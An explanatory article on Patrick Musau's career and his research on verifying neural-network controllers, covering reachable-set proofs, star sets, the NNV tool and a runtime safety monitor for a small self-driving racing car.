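# Patrick Musau's research on the safety of systems controlled by neural networks

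## Patrick Musau's education, research group and career

Patrick Musau is a software engineer at Google. Before that, as a doctoral student at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, he studied how to show that a machine controlled by a neural network is safe. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, often many thousands of them, that a training process adjusts to fit data. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so an engineer cannot check it by reading it, as they might with ordinary control software.

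In his dissertation, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2022), Musau asks how an engineer can build evidence that an autonomous system meets its requirements, given the engineer's assumptions about its surroundings and components. He thinks it unrealistic to expect that anyone will ever verify every part of such a system. He aims instead to show an acceptable level of safety, using methods that are both rigorous and practical.

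He names three obstacles: building a mathematical model of the machine that omits only inessential details, stating precisely what correct behaviour is, and finding a technique for checking the model against that statement. The dissertation concentrates on the last two, but the quality of the model remains a problem, as even the toy example at the end of this section shows.

### Education and career

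Musau went to secondary school in Kenya and entered Furman University in Greenville, South Carolina, in 2013. He graduated in 2017 with a double major in physics and in computing and applied mathematics, according to Furman magazine's *The Enigma Maker* (2021). Andrea Tartaro, a computer scientist at Furman, taught him in three courses and in summer research.

He went straight on to Vanderbilt to join the research group of Taylor T. Johnson, who works on proving that software-controlled machines behave correctly. According to Vanderbilt University's *Patrick Musau*, a profile page from his student years, he arrived in the summer of 2017, while Johnson's October 2025 curriculum vitae lists him as starting that fall. His early work there was on simulated underwater vehicles and on F1/10, a one-tenth-scale, open-source self-driving racing car. He also helped develop the group's Neural Network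 Verification tool, NNV. In 2019 he was on the Vanderbilt teams at two F1/10 races and at a drone contest of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research.

Before finishing his dissertation, he also interned at Open Robotics, which at the time developed ROS, a widely used set of software for building robots. The safety monitor in his dissertation runs on ROS.

Johnson congratulated Musau on his defence in a post of 30 April 2022, which Musau reproduces on his website. The title page of his dissertation, for a PhD in electrical engineering, is dated 31 May 2022.

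Musau's role in founding the security company ARMS Cyber is unclear. In 2021 Furman magazine called him a co-founder, together with the engineers Brad and Tim Potteiger. The company's idea was to randomise software so that an attack that works on one computer fails on the next. But Vanderbilt University's *Alumni cybersecurity startup receives new grants accolades* (December 2021) lists the co-founders as the two Potteigers and Michael Bryant, and does not mention Musau. He may have left between the two articles, or the two universities may have meant different things by "co-founder".

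Musau describes himself as a software engineer on Google's Machine Learning Architecture and Performance Team in a March 2026 copy of his website. Johnson had already placed him at Google in lecture slides that were online by July 2024. Neither gives a start date, so the move can only be dated to between the spring of 2022 and the summer of 2024. Musau writes that the team tries to improve the performance and affordability of AI applications, which involves modelling how fast programs will run and designing hardware and software together. His dissertation addressed a different problem, the safety of systems controlled by neural networks. He mentions no papers from the Google job, and he is known in this field for his research at Vanderbilt.

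### The research group and its funding

Johnson moved to Vanderbilt from the University of Texas at Arlington in August 2016, about a year before Musau arrived. His group is the Verification and Validation for Intelligent and Trustworthy Autonomy Laboratory, or VeriVITAL. He supervised Musau's dissertation, co-authored the papers that several of its chapters are based on, and advised the student racing teams. He is now an associate professor and associate dean at Vanderbilt.

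Johnson also brought to the group an algorithm that predates Musau's time there. Calculating where a machine could end up is usually too slow to do in a moving car, but in 2016 Johnson, Stanley Bak and two colleagues published a way to do it within a time limit fixed in advance. Musau's monitor builds on this method. Bak had worked with Johnson at the Air Force Research Laboratory in the summers of 2014 and 2015, and he later sat on Musau's dissertation committee with Johnson, Gabor Karsai, Janos Sztipanovits and Richard Alan Peters. Bak and Johnson have also helped run an annual competition for neural-network verification tools since 2021.

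Hoang-Dung Tran contributed most to the other half of the group's work, proving properties of a network before anyone uses it. Tran finished his doctorate in 2020 and won a dissertation award from the IEEE, a professional society for engineers. The award was for using "star sets" to verify neural networks at scale, according to Vanderbilt University's *Tran receives IEEE cyber-physical systems dissertation award*. A star set represents a region by a centre, some direction vectors and linear constraints on how far one may move along them. Musau co-wrote a 2021 journal paper on this method, which Tran led, and he credits Tran with teaching him how to be a graduate student. Tran went first to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and is now an assistant professor at the University of Florida, according to that university's *Dung Tran*. The university records research grants to him that begin in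 late 2025 and 2026.

Two students from Musau's cohort worked on both of the 2022 racing-car papers that Musau partly reprinted in his dissertation. Nathaniel Hamilton studied reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and was first author of the paper comparing ways to train a network to drive. Johnson's slides list him at Parallax Research. Diego Manzanas Lopez wrote his dissertation on learning and verifying systems with neural-network components. He also worked on the star-set paper, so he contributed to both halves of the group's research. He stayed at Vanderbilt as a postdoctoral researcher from fall 2022 and was still there in October 2025.

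Much of the funding came from the US military. Musau acknowledges the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, three NSF grants, and the Assured Autonomy programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Department of Defense. Vanderbilt's project in the DARPA programme was worth $7.2 million and ran from April 2018 to January 2023. Johnson was one of its leaders, and Karsai and Sztipanovits also took part.

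Musau also thanks the National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship, a Department of Defense scheme for doctoral students. Johnson lists these fellowships for two of Musau's co-authors, Hamilton in 2019 and Preston Robinette in 2021, but not for Musau. Their fellowships probably explain the acknowledgement.

### How to prove that a moving machine is safe

A cyber-physical system is a machine, such as a car or an underwater vehicle, whose software and physical behaviour engineers must analyse together. One reason is that the software's timing can affect safety. A slow response from a word processor annoys the user, but Musau gives the example of an airbag, where a small delay can kill the passenger even though the software has reached the right decision.

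A neural-network control system consists of a physical system and the neural network that controls it, each continually affecting the other. In a self-driving car, sensors measure the distance to the walls, the network turns those measurements into a steering angle, the car moves, and the sensors take new measurements. A slightly bad steering command puts the car a little off course, which changes the network's next inputs and may take the car somewhere the training data never covered. A network's accuracy on a fixed list of examples therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will drive.

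Engineers can test whether the car is safe by driving it, in a simulator or on a track, and counting the crashes. Such testing is useful and industry relies on it, but it covers only the cases that somebody tried. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the proof covers, including cases nobody has tested. The guarantee can still fail for the real car if the model is inaccurate or the car meets a case the proof doesn't cover.

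A common way to construct such a proof is to compute a reachable set, which is all the states a system could be in during a given period, from a given range of starting states and inputs. A state is a list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as its position, heading and speed. If no state in the reachable set is dangerous, the model is safe for that period.

A car on a straight line is enough to see how this works. Suppose that it starts somewhere between 0 and 0.1 m from a mark on the floor and moves forward at a constant speed between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s. Nobody knows the exact values. If the starting position is x₀ and the speed is v, the position after t seconds is

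x(t) = x₀ + vt.

After one second, the car can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.2 m from the mark. The lower limit comes from the rearmost start and the lowest speed (0 + 0.9), and the upper limit comes from the foremost start and the highest speed (0.1 + 1.1).

If there is an obstacle at 1.3 m, the car has not reached it, whatever its true start and speed were. Showing this took two additions instead of a long series of trial runs. If the obstacle is at 1.15 m, the car may have reached it, but only if it started in the front half of its range and moved at 1.05 m/s or more. If the start and speed are both random, with every value in their ranges equally likely, the car reaches the obstacle in one run out of sixteen. Someone who made ten test runs would see no collision slightly more than half the time, and might well conclude that the car was safe.

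Checking only where the car could be at the end of the second can miss a collision. An obstacle at 0.5 m is outside the final range of 0.9 to 1.2 m, but the car would hit it on the way there. The calculation therefore has to cover the whole second, during which the car may be anywhere from 0 to 1.2 m. In practice, programs divide the second into short intervals, calculate the region the car could occupy during each one, and check every region against the obstacles.

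This equation is too simple to describe real vehicles, which turn and skid and whose speed depends on the controller. Musau notes that for most such systems the exact reachable set is extremely hard to compute, and for some no general procedure for computing it can exist. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and may also contain states that cannot occur.

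Suppose a tool reports that the toy car is between 0.8 and 1.35 m from the mark after one second. This range is too wide at both ends, but the error is harmless. An obstacle at 1.4 m is still certainly out of reach, and the only drawback is a false alarm for an obstacle at 1.3 m, which is inside the range although the car cannot get there. If the tool reported a range that was too narrow, such as 0.95 to 1.12 m, it would treat an obstacle at 1.15 m as out of reach, and the car could hit it. A proof of safety can therefore tolerate only ranges that are too wide.

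Too much overestimation makes the proof useless. A tool that always reported "somewhere between 0 and 100 m" would be correct but could never show that the machine is safe. The error also tends to build up, because each step starts from the range at the end of the previous one. A neural network makes this worse, because a wider range of positions widens the range of measurements the network might receive, and so the range of steering commands the tool must allow for. Tighter sets take more computing time, which can grow exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe the machine. Much of the research in this field tries to find sets tight enough to be useful in the time available.

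The results still depend on the model. If the toy car can reach 1.25 m/s, it may hit the obstacle at 1.3 m, even though the proof that it could not is valid for the slower car in the model. Musau accepts this limitation and describes safety assurance as making the most credible argument possible, without an absolute guarantee.

Engineers can do these calculations before a machine goes into use or while it is running. A proof done beforehand may take hours, but it has to analyse the network itself and cover every starting state the designers want to include. While the machine is running, the calculation must finish in a fraction of a second, but it only has to work out where the network's latest command could lead, starting from roughly where the sensors place the machine. Musau worked on the first approach with the group, on NNV, and then on the second in his dissertation, for which he designed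 a monitor that doesn't require any analysis of the controller.

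## Checking neural networks before use: benchmarks, star sets and the NNV tool

Between 2018 and 2022, Musau worked on about a dozen papers on proving properties of neural networks before they are used. He led only one of the papers discussed here, a 2018 benchmark, and co-wrote the rest. Tran led the papers on star sets and NNV. Manzanas Lopez led those on closed-loop benchmarks, an underwater vehicle and neural differential equations. Weiming Xiang, then also at Vanderbilt, led a survey of the field.

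### Test problems and a friendly competition

A benchmark is a published test problem on which researchers can compare their tools. Musau and Johnson wrote one that uses continuous-time recurrent neural networks. The neurons in such a network feed into one another, and their values change continuously according to a differential equation, as a car's position and speed do. Engineers can therefore try a tool made for physical systems on the network itself.

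In 2019 Manzanas Lopez, Musau, Tran and Johnson proposed test problems in which a neural network controls a physical system. That year ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify physical systems, added a category for neural-network control systems. Johnson co-founded the category, and the report on its first round appears in *Patrick Musau's Publications* on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. In 2021 three tools attempted seven problems, according to an abstract on a Vanderbilt University project page. The organisers did not rank the tools because the problems were diverse, there was no shared hardware and the competition was still at an early stage.

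Adaptive cruise control is a typical problem for these tools, and Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe one version in *NNV*. A car with a neural-network controller is travelling at 30 to 30.5 m/s, 59 to 62 m behind another car, when the driver in front brakes suddenly. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 m plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed, or about 52 m at the start. The network issues a command every tenth of a second, so a tool must follow both cars through 50 rounds of measurement, command and movement, for every starting position and speed in the given ranges.

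In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) compared verifying every part of an autonomous system to proving that a microprocessor with billions of transistors does everything its designers want, and thought the autonomous system would be far harder to verify. The computation needed for such checks typically grows exponentially with the size of the system, and the systems keep growing. The researchers expected more from safety architectures and from monitoring a system while it runs, the approach Musau's dissertation later took.

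### How a star set passes through a network

In symbols, a star set with centre c and direction vectors v₁, …, vₘ is

Θ = { c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d }

The matrix C and the vector d define the linear constraints on the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. For example, the square with corners at (±1, ±1) has centre (0, 0), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and constraints −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1.

The networks in this work mostly alternate between two operations. One is a linear step, which multiplies the input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. It turns a star into another star with centre Wc + b, directions Wv₁, …, Wvₘ and the same constraints. The result is exact and takes little computation. The group's previous method, which Tran, Musau and colleagues published earlier in 2019 in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used ordinary polyhedra,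 for which the same step takes a lot of computation.

After the linear step, each neuron applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input is positive everywhere in the star, nothing changes. If it is negative everywhere, the neuron's output is zero. If it can have either sign, the exact method splits the star in two, adding the constraint x ≥ 0 to one part and x ≤ 0 to the other, and sets the neuron's output to zero in the second part. Each such neuron can double the number of stars, so a network of N neurons could produce 2ᴺ. Some difficulty of this kind is probably unavoidable, because checking even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, as Tran and Xiang (2020) point out in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*. Every known method can therefore take exponentially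 long in the worst case.

A network with two neurons shows why splitting is worth the trouble. Let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

A tool that tracks each neuron's range separately calculates that ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1], and therefore that y lies in [0, 2]. But y can't reach 2, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

The star method starts with x = α, where −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The linear step gives the pair (α, −α). The first neuron's input can be positive or negative, so the method splits the star in two. Where α ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs α and the second outputs 0, so y = α. Where α ≤ 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −α, so y = −α. Each half gives the range [0, 1], which is the exact answer. Splitting on two neurons can produce four stars, but this example produces only two because the first split also settles the sign of the second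 neuron's input.

The approximate method never splits. When a neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, it adds a new coefficient for the output z and constrains it to a triangle around the true function:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

In the example, the last constraint limits the two outputs to at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1 for every x, so a single star also gives [0, 1]. The star still contains combinations that cannot occur, such as x = 0 with y = 1, and in a deeper network such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

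### Results on aircraft and image networks

In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried both methods on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and scores five possible pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. One property to prove is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score in certain encounters.

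The exact star method proved all 17 reported combinations of network and property safe, on average 19 times as fast as Reluplex, an established tool that searches for violations by logical case analysis. However, the star method ran on 90 processor cores, while Reluplex does not use parallel computing. In the one single-core comparison, the star method took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. With ten cores, the star method took 80 seconds, so its advantage in that case came from dividing the work easily among processors.

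On one core, the approximate method was on average 118 times as fast as Reluplex, and it proved 14 of the 17 cases. Two other approximate methods, which the group reimplemented in its own tool, proved five and six. The faster of the two used zonotopes, a simpler kind of set, and often finished in under a tenth of a second, but its sets were usually too loose to prove anything.

The exact method can also find every input that causes a failure. It uses the same coefficients α in every layer, so the constraints that pick out the unsafe outputs also pick out the inputs that produce them. Tran and colleagues altered a property so that one network would violate it. The reachable set consisted of 421 stars, far below the theoretical limit of 2³⁰⁰, and 60 of them contained unsafe outputs. Tracing these back to the inputs took about a second.

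Image networks were harder to verify. For a handwritten "1" and a network with 250 neurons, the approximate method proved that changing every pixel's normalised value by up to 0.0101 could not change the network's answer. With zonotopes, the limit was 0.0087. The exact method ran out of memory on the smallest of the five networks, which had 140 neurons, and exceeded its one-hour limit on the others.

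In the 2020 NNV paper, on which Musau was fourth author, Tran and colleagues checked two properties on all 45 aircraft networks. For each property, the exact star-set method found 42 networks safe and three unsafe, in agreement with the other exact tools. It took 1,371 seconds on one property, compared with 28,454 for Reluplex and 416 for ReluVal, a tool based on intervals. On the other property, it took 470 seconds and ReluVal took 27. The approximate method took 52 and 19 seconds, respectively, but left 16 and 13 networks undecided.

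### From a network to a moving machine

NNV, which the group wrote in MATLAB, also combines a network with a model of the physical system it controls. It starts from a set of possible states and computes every command the network might give. It then computes the set of states the system could reach under those commands before the next command, and feeds that set back into the network.

Errors build up in this loop if the tool doesn't track which command belongs to which state. Suppose a machine is up to 1 m from its target on either side, and the controller halves that distance at every step. From position x, the command is −x/2 and the new position is x/2. A tool that stores the position as [−1, 1] and the command as [−0.5, 0.5], without the link between them, has to allow for a new position anywhere in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps it would report that the machine could be 57 m from the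 target, when it is actually within a millimetre. A star set keeps the link because it describes the state and the command with the same coefficients.

The network splits the stars again at every time step, so in the exact method their number grows quickly. The approximate method replaces all the stars with one box around them after each step, which keeps the calculation short but loses some of the relationships between variables. If this looser set touches the unsafe region, NNV runs 1,000 random simulations to look for a real violation and returns "unknown" if it finds none.

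On the cruise-control problem, using a model without friction, NNV proved the car safe when the lead car started at 27 m/s or more and found violations when it started more slowly. With a small friction term added, NNV found violations at every starting speed, which Tran and colleagues called surprising. They had trained the network on the model without friction, and they warned that controllers trained in simulation may fail on real machines for the same reason. The result also suggests that the controller had little safety margin even where the proof succeeded. The model with friction took 23 times as long to check on average, about five minutes for each range of speeds.

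Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), including Musau, studied an emergency braking system in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*. Because star sets keep the link between state and command, the team could use them to find the entire region of starting conditions from which the system was safe, while polyhedra could not prove it safe.

In 2020 Manzanas Lopez, Musau and their colleagues applied star sets to an unmanned underwater vehicle whose neural network had to steer it clear of a fixed object in its path. The control loop had four components, including the controller and the vehicle, and the analysis carried star sets through all of them. A tool that used plain ranges would lose information at each component, so this longer loop is a more demanding test of the method than cruise control.

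The group also extended NNV to other kinds of network. Musau was third author of a 2021 paper on networks that label every pixel of an image. In it, the group introduced a "relaxed" analysis, which lets the user choose what share of the optimisation problems to solve exactly, to save time. In 2022 he was second author, after Manzanas Lopez, of a paper on neural ordinary differential equations, networks in which a differential equation replaces some or all of the layers. Like his 2018 benchmark, the paper dealt with continuous-time models, but the group now had its own tool, an extension of NNV, which it tested on classification and control problems.

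### What the tools can do in 2026

NNV is still under development, but other tools now solve many more problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that NNV came fifth of 13 in that year's round of the annual competition, which Bak and Johnson help to run. It settled 1,991 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from NNV, but 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

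The aircraft networks are still in the competition, but each tool now has 116 seconds per property, whereas Reluplex had up to 24 hours in the 2019 experiments. NNV still uses some of the techniques from Musau's time. It first looks for a counterexample, then tries the relaxed analysis, then a version of the star method that uses zonotopes to reduce computation, and finally the exact method. Musau also co-authored the paper on the zonotope step, *Verification of piecewise deep neural networks*, with Tran, Pal and colleagues.

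The tool that came second, Vibecheck, also uses star sets, along with several other methods. Bak and Doug Wehbe had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months.

The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, bounds the network's output from below with a simple linear function. If that doesn't settle the question, it cuts the range of inputs into smaller pieces and tries again. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these pieces at once. NNV, by contrast, does nearly all its work on ordinary processors.

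Li and colleagues also show how to check a controlled machine without following it through time. Their method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the tool can prove that one step of the controlled system always reduces this quantity, the machine will settle at the target when it starts close enough. The proof covers a single step from every state in a region, so no error can build up over 50 steps. However, an engineer must first find the function, often by training another network. VNN-COMP includes related problems, in which a network certifies that a controller is safe, but only for machines whose state consists of two to six numbers.

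Even the best tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, has trouble with moderately large image networks. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, tested it on six networks whose training had made them easier to verify, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 images. The tool ran out of time on 5% of the images, and on 14% for the worst network. One of the six networks classified 84% of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66% that tiny changes to the pixels would not alter the answer.

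Johnson's group has concentrated on covering more kinds of network and question. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends star sets to video, to networks that work on graphs such as power grids, and to errors in a network's weights. In a test on 100 images of digits, with small errors in the weights of one layer, NNV3 proved the answer safe for 69 images, while an earlier method did so for 13. The video results are more modest, with NNV3 verifying seven of ten clips that were each only four frames long.

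For networks too large for a proof, NNV3 offers a statistical guarantee. It runs the network on thousands of sampled inputs and computes a set that should contain the output for at least 99.9% of new inputs drawn in the same way, with 99.9% confidence. This took about two minutes per property on a small object detector. But the set may leave out rare outputs, including dangerous ones, because it is not an over-approximation. NNV3 also cannot yet analyse attention, a mechanism central to large language models, although Tumlin and colleagues have begun work on it.

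## Driving a small racing car with neural networks and a safety monitor

One of the networks that Musau and his colleagues used to steer a racing car has 1.6 million parameters, and Musau argues that proof methods can't yet handle networks as large as real vehicles need. Others have only 128 hidden neurons, fewer than half as many as the aircraft networks that NNV can check. But to check even these, a tool would need a model of what the car's sensors measure from every position on the track, and Musau sees no clear way to build one for a camera. In his dissertation, he therefore checks the network's commands while the car is moving instead of analyzing the network itself.

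The car is the F1/10, which Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues designed with the same kinds of hardware and software as a full-size self-driving car. It carries stereo cameras, motion sensors, a small Nvidia computer and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. A simulator reproduces the same sensors, so researchers can move a controller from the simulated car to the real one with little extra work. Evans, Trumpp and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* that the car's small size makes it cheap and safe to develop fast driving algorithms, even though the cars inevitably crash.

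### Copying an expert or learning by trial and error

Before building the monitor, Musau worked on a study, led by Hamilton, of how well neural networks drive this car without one. The team trained four networks of the same design. Each takes nine lidar distances from across the half-circle in front of the car and outputs a steering angle of up to 34 degrees left or right. During training, the car drove at a fixed speed of 1 m/s.

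Two of the networks learned to imitate a conventional program that follows the middle of the track. One trained on data from a single simulated track, Porto, and the other on data from three tracks. The other two networks learned by reinforcement on Porto, with a reward for progress around the track. One used the DDPG algorithm and the other used SAC, which differs mainly in encouraging varied experience during training.

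The team ran each network 30 times per test in simulation, for up to 60 seconds each time, and ten times on a real track. The table gives the percentage of runs without a collision.

| Network | Porto | Porto with cones | Walker | Barca | Real track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one track | 100 | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Imitation, three tracks | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DDPG | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
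| SAC | 100 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

On Porto, the reinforcement networks drove farther (143 and 144 m) than the imitation networks (121 and 125 m) because they cut the corners. (All these distances are about twice what a car could cover in a minute at 1 m/s. Musau doesn't explain this, and the simulated car may have been going faster than stated.) Cutting corners leaves less room for error. At a nominal 1.5 m/s, DDPG crashed in every run and SAC in a fifth of them, while the imitation networks crashed in only one or two of 30 runs.

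None of the networks had been trained with traffic cones. SAC avoided a collision in 29 of 30 runs, while the other three networks crashed every time. SAC drove farther with the cones than without them because the last cone made it turn earlier and take a better line. Its success may therefore be partly due to where the team placed the cones.

Walker, one of the two new tracks, has a fork, and the one-track imitation network drove straight into the corner between the branches in every run. Barca, the other, has a sharp turn that neither reinforcement learning network could take. The three-track network had a perfect record on both tracks, but it had trained on them.

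On the real track, which is about 13 m around, this ranking reversed. The three-track network crashed in all ten runs after less than 6 m, and DDPG after 2 m. The one-track imitation network averaged 54 m without touching anything. SAC averaged 62 m but bumped the side of the track about five times per run. The team tolerated these bumps, but in simulation they had counted as collisions, and under that rule SAC would have failed every run.

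Hamilton, Musau and their colleagues suspect that the three-track network was fitted too closely to the simulator, where the car could always stay 1 m from the left wall. Most of the real track is less than 1 m wide. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They also tested only one network of each kind, the best of at least three training attempts, so a different training run might have changed the networks' ranking.

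The team recommends reinforcement learning for controllers that must move from simulation to the real world, and Evans and colleagues cite the study as evidence that it copes better with unfamiliar situations than imitation learning does. The results on the real car only weakly support this, because one of the two networks of each type got round the track and the other did not. The results show more clearly that success in simulation was a poor guide to performance on the real track. Some imitation networks with very low errors on recorded data could not complete a single lap.

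### A safety controller and a switch

To handle this unpredictability, Musau used a simplex architecture, in which a switch transfers control from an unverified controller to a simpler safety controller when danger is predicted. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another, and cites a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Musau compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. The hard part is deciding when to step in, because a student can't learn to drive if the instructor always keeps control to stay safe.

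Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, made this decision by calculating a reachable set. They used an algorithm by Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, an earlier version of their 2016 method, and extended it to check for obstacles and track walls. The system works as follows, 20 times a second:

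1. The monitor takes the network's latest steering command and an estimate of the car's position, heading and speed.
2. It calculates a series of boxes that together contain every state the car could be in over the next second if it held that command.
3. It checks whether any box overlaps a wall or an obstacle on a map.
4. While time remains, it repeats the calculation with shorter time steps, which give tighter boxes and can clear up a false alarm.
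5. If the final boxes are clear, the command goes to the car. If not, the safety controller takes over and steers towards gaps in the lidar readings.
6. The network gets control back once its commands have been safe for 25 control periods, or 1.25 seconds.

The team chose to look one second ahead based on how long the real car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. The calculation usually had 25 milliseconds to run, half the time between commands.

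The 1.25-second wait before the network gets control back prevents rapid switching between the controllers, which can itself make a car unstable, but the length of the wait did not come from a proof. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, simulated their safety controller from thousands of starting states and used the longest recovery time, 12.45 seconds, as the minimum wait. This is more cautious, but the better-performing controller stays off for much longer.

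### Calculating where the car could go

The monitor describes the car by its position (x, y), heading θ and speed v. With a dot for the rate of change, the equations are

ẋ = v cos θ

ẏ = v sin θ

θ̇ = v tan δ / L

v̇ = −cₐv + cₐcₘ(u − cₕ)

Here δ is the steering angle, u is the throttle setting and L is the distance between the axles (0.45 m). The team found the constants cₐ, cₘ and cₕ by fitting the equations to recorded drives. The equations ignore sideways slip, which is small at low speed.

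At 1 m/s with the steering at its full 34 degrees, the car turns at

θ̇ = 1 × tan 34° / 0.45 ≈ 1.5 radians per second,

or about 86 degrees per second. If it starts parallel to a straight wall and holds this command for a second, it moves about 0.62 m sideways. In the middle of a track 1 m wide, it would hit the wall. A network that steered this hard for a twentieth of a second and then straightened up might be perfectly safe, but the monitor would still stop it, because the calculation holds each command for the full second.

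The same turn shows why halving the time step tightens the boxes. The car's sideways speed depends on its heading, which changes during the step, so the algorithm has to allow for every heading the car could have during the step. In a simplified version of the calculation, the first 0.1-second step covers headings from 0 to 0.15 radians, and so sideways speeds from 0 to 15 cm/s. The box has to include every sideways movement from 0 to 1.5 cm, although the car actually moves 0.75 cm.

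With two steps of 0.05 seconds, the algorithm can account for the car having already started to turn when the second step begins, so the range shrinks to about 0.4 to 1.1 cm, half as wide as before. Over the whole second, using twenty steps instead of ten reduces the uncertainty in sideways position from 10 cm to 5 cm.

Each halving doubles the number of boxes, so it roughly doubles the computing time. The program uses this to estimate whether it can finish another pass, and stops if it probably can't. In simulation it typically completed about five passes in 25 milliseconds. The fifth pass uses 160 steps and reduces the uncertainty in this example to about 6 mm.

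### Results with the monitor

The team tested the monitor with four newly trained controllers. The first two, a SAC network and a network that learned by imitation to steer from lidar readings, had the same small design as before. The third was the large network, which learned by imitation to steer from camera images. The fourth, ARS, was trained by reinforcement learning like SAC, but instead of using a neural network, it just multiplies 271 lidar readings by fixed weights.

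The team made 1,440 simulated runs with the monitor, each lasting up to a minute, and placed six cones at random in half of them. In total, 93 runs ended in a collision, or about one for every 15 minutes of driving. Without a monitor, three of the four networks in the earlier study hit something in every run with cones on the track. The two studies put the cones in different places, so the comparison is rough, but the monitor almost certainly prevented many crashes.

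Of the 93 collisions, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s with the two imitation controllers. Friction in the simulator differed from friction on the real car, and the one-second prediction was too short. These collisions stopped when the team lengthened the prediction in later experiments.

The monitor also took control from the networks much of the time. This table shows the percentage of the time each controller drove at 1 m/s.

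| Controller | Simulation with cones | Simulation without cones | Real track without cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera imitation | 54 | 79 | 10 |
| Lidar imitation | 61 | 95 | 16 |
| SAC | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| ARS | 46 | 50 | 22 |

With cones, the lidar imitation network drove 83% of the time at 0.5 m/s but only 33% at 1.5 m/s. SAC drove the least at all three speeds, probably because it tended to turn close to the walls, which kept setting off the monitor.

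On the real car, the team made 80 runs at 0.5 and 1 m/s and saw no collisions. The laboratory was too small to add cones. Depending on the settings, the learned controllers drove only 9% to 26% of the time, so the lack of collisions is better evidence for the safety controller than for the monitor's ability to supervise a network. Eighty runs are also too few to rule out occasional crashes. If the true rate were one crash in 27 runs, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

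Musau attributes most of the interventions to the narrow track and to the assumption that the car holds each command for a full second. He would like the calculation to predict how the network will correct its steering, but that would require sensor models, which are hard to build.

The calculation usually finished on time. On the real car with the 25-millisecond limit, it ran over in at most 0.07% of checks on average, or about once every 70 seconds. With a 10-millisecond limit, it ran over in between about 0.5% and 1.7% of checks. The simulation computer, which also had to run the simulated world, missed up to 4.7% of its 25-millisecond deadlines. The real car's results look somewhat better than they otherwise would because each pass stops as soon as it finds a possible collision, which happened often on the narrow track.

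### What "provable guarantees of safety" covers

Musau writes that the algorithm "provides provable guarantees of safety". The guarantee covers only the next second, during which the car will not touch anything on the map if its actual state matches the one the monitor starts from, it moves as the equations predict and it holds its command. The real car's safety also depends on several other conditions.

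First, the equations have to be accurate. The team checked them against recorded drives and found a small average error, but a proof needs a limit on the largest error, and the simulations showed that different friction can lead to crashes. The algorithm can allow for a range of possible behaviour if someone has measured how wide that range should be, and Musau tested this in later experiments.

The map also has to be complete, because the monitor relied on wall and cone positions supplied in advance. If somebody added a cone after the team had made the map, the safety controller's lidar could detect it, but the cone would not cause the monitor to hand over control.

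Musau's system ran on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a program will get processor time, so a safety check may finish too late to be useful. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, object that earlier algorithms of this kind only become more precise the longer they run, whereas many safety-critical systems need a firm upper limit on computing time. To protect the monitor from other software, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put the neural network and the safety functions in separate compartments on one chip. The network runs under Linux, and the safety functions run under an operating system that can enforce deadlines. If the network is late, the backup controller takes over. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

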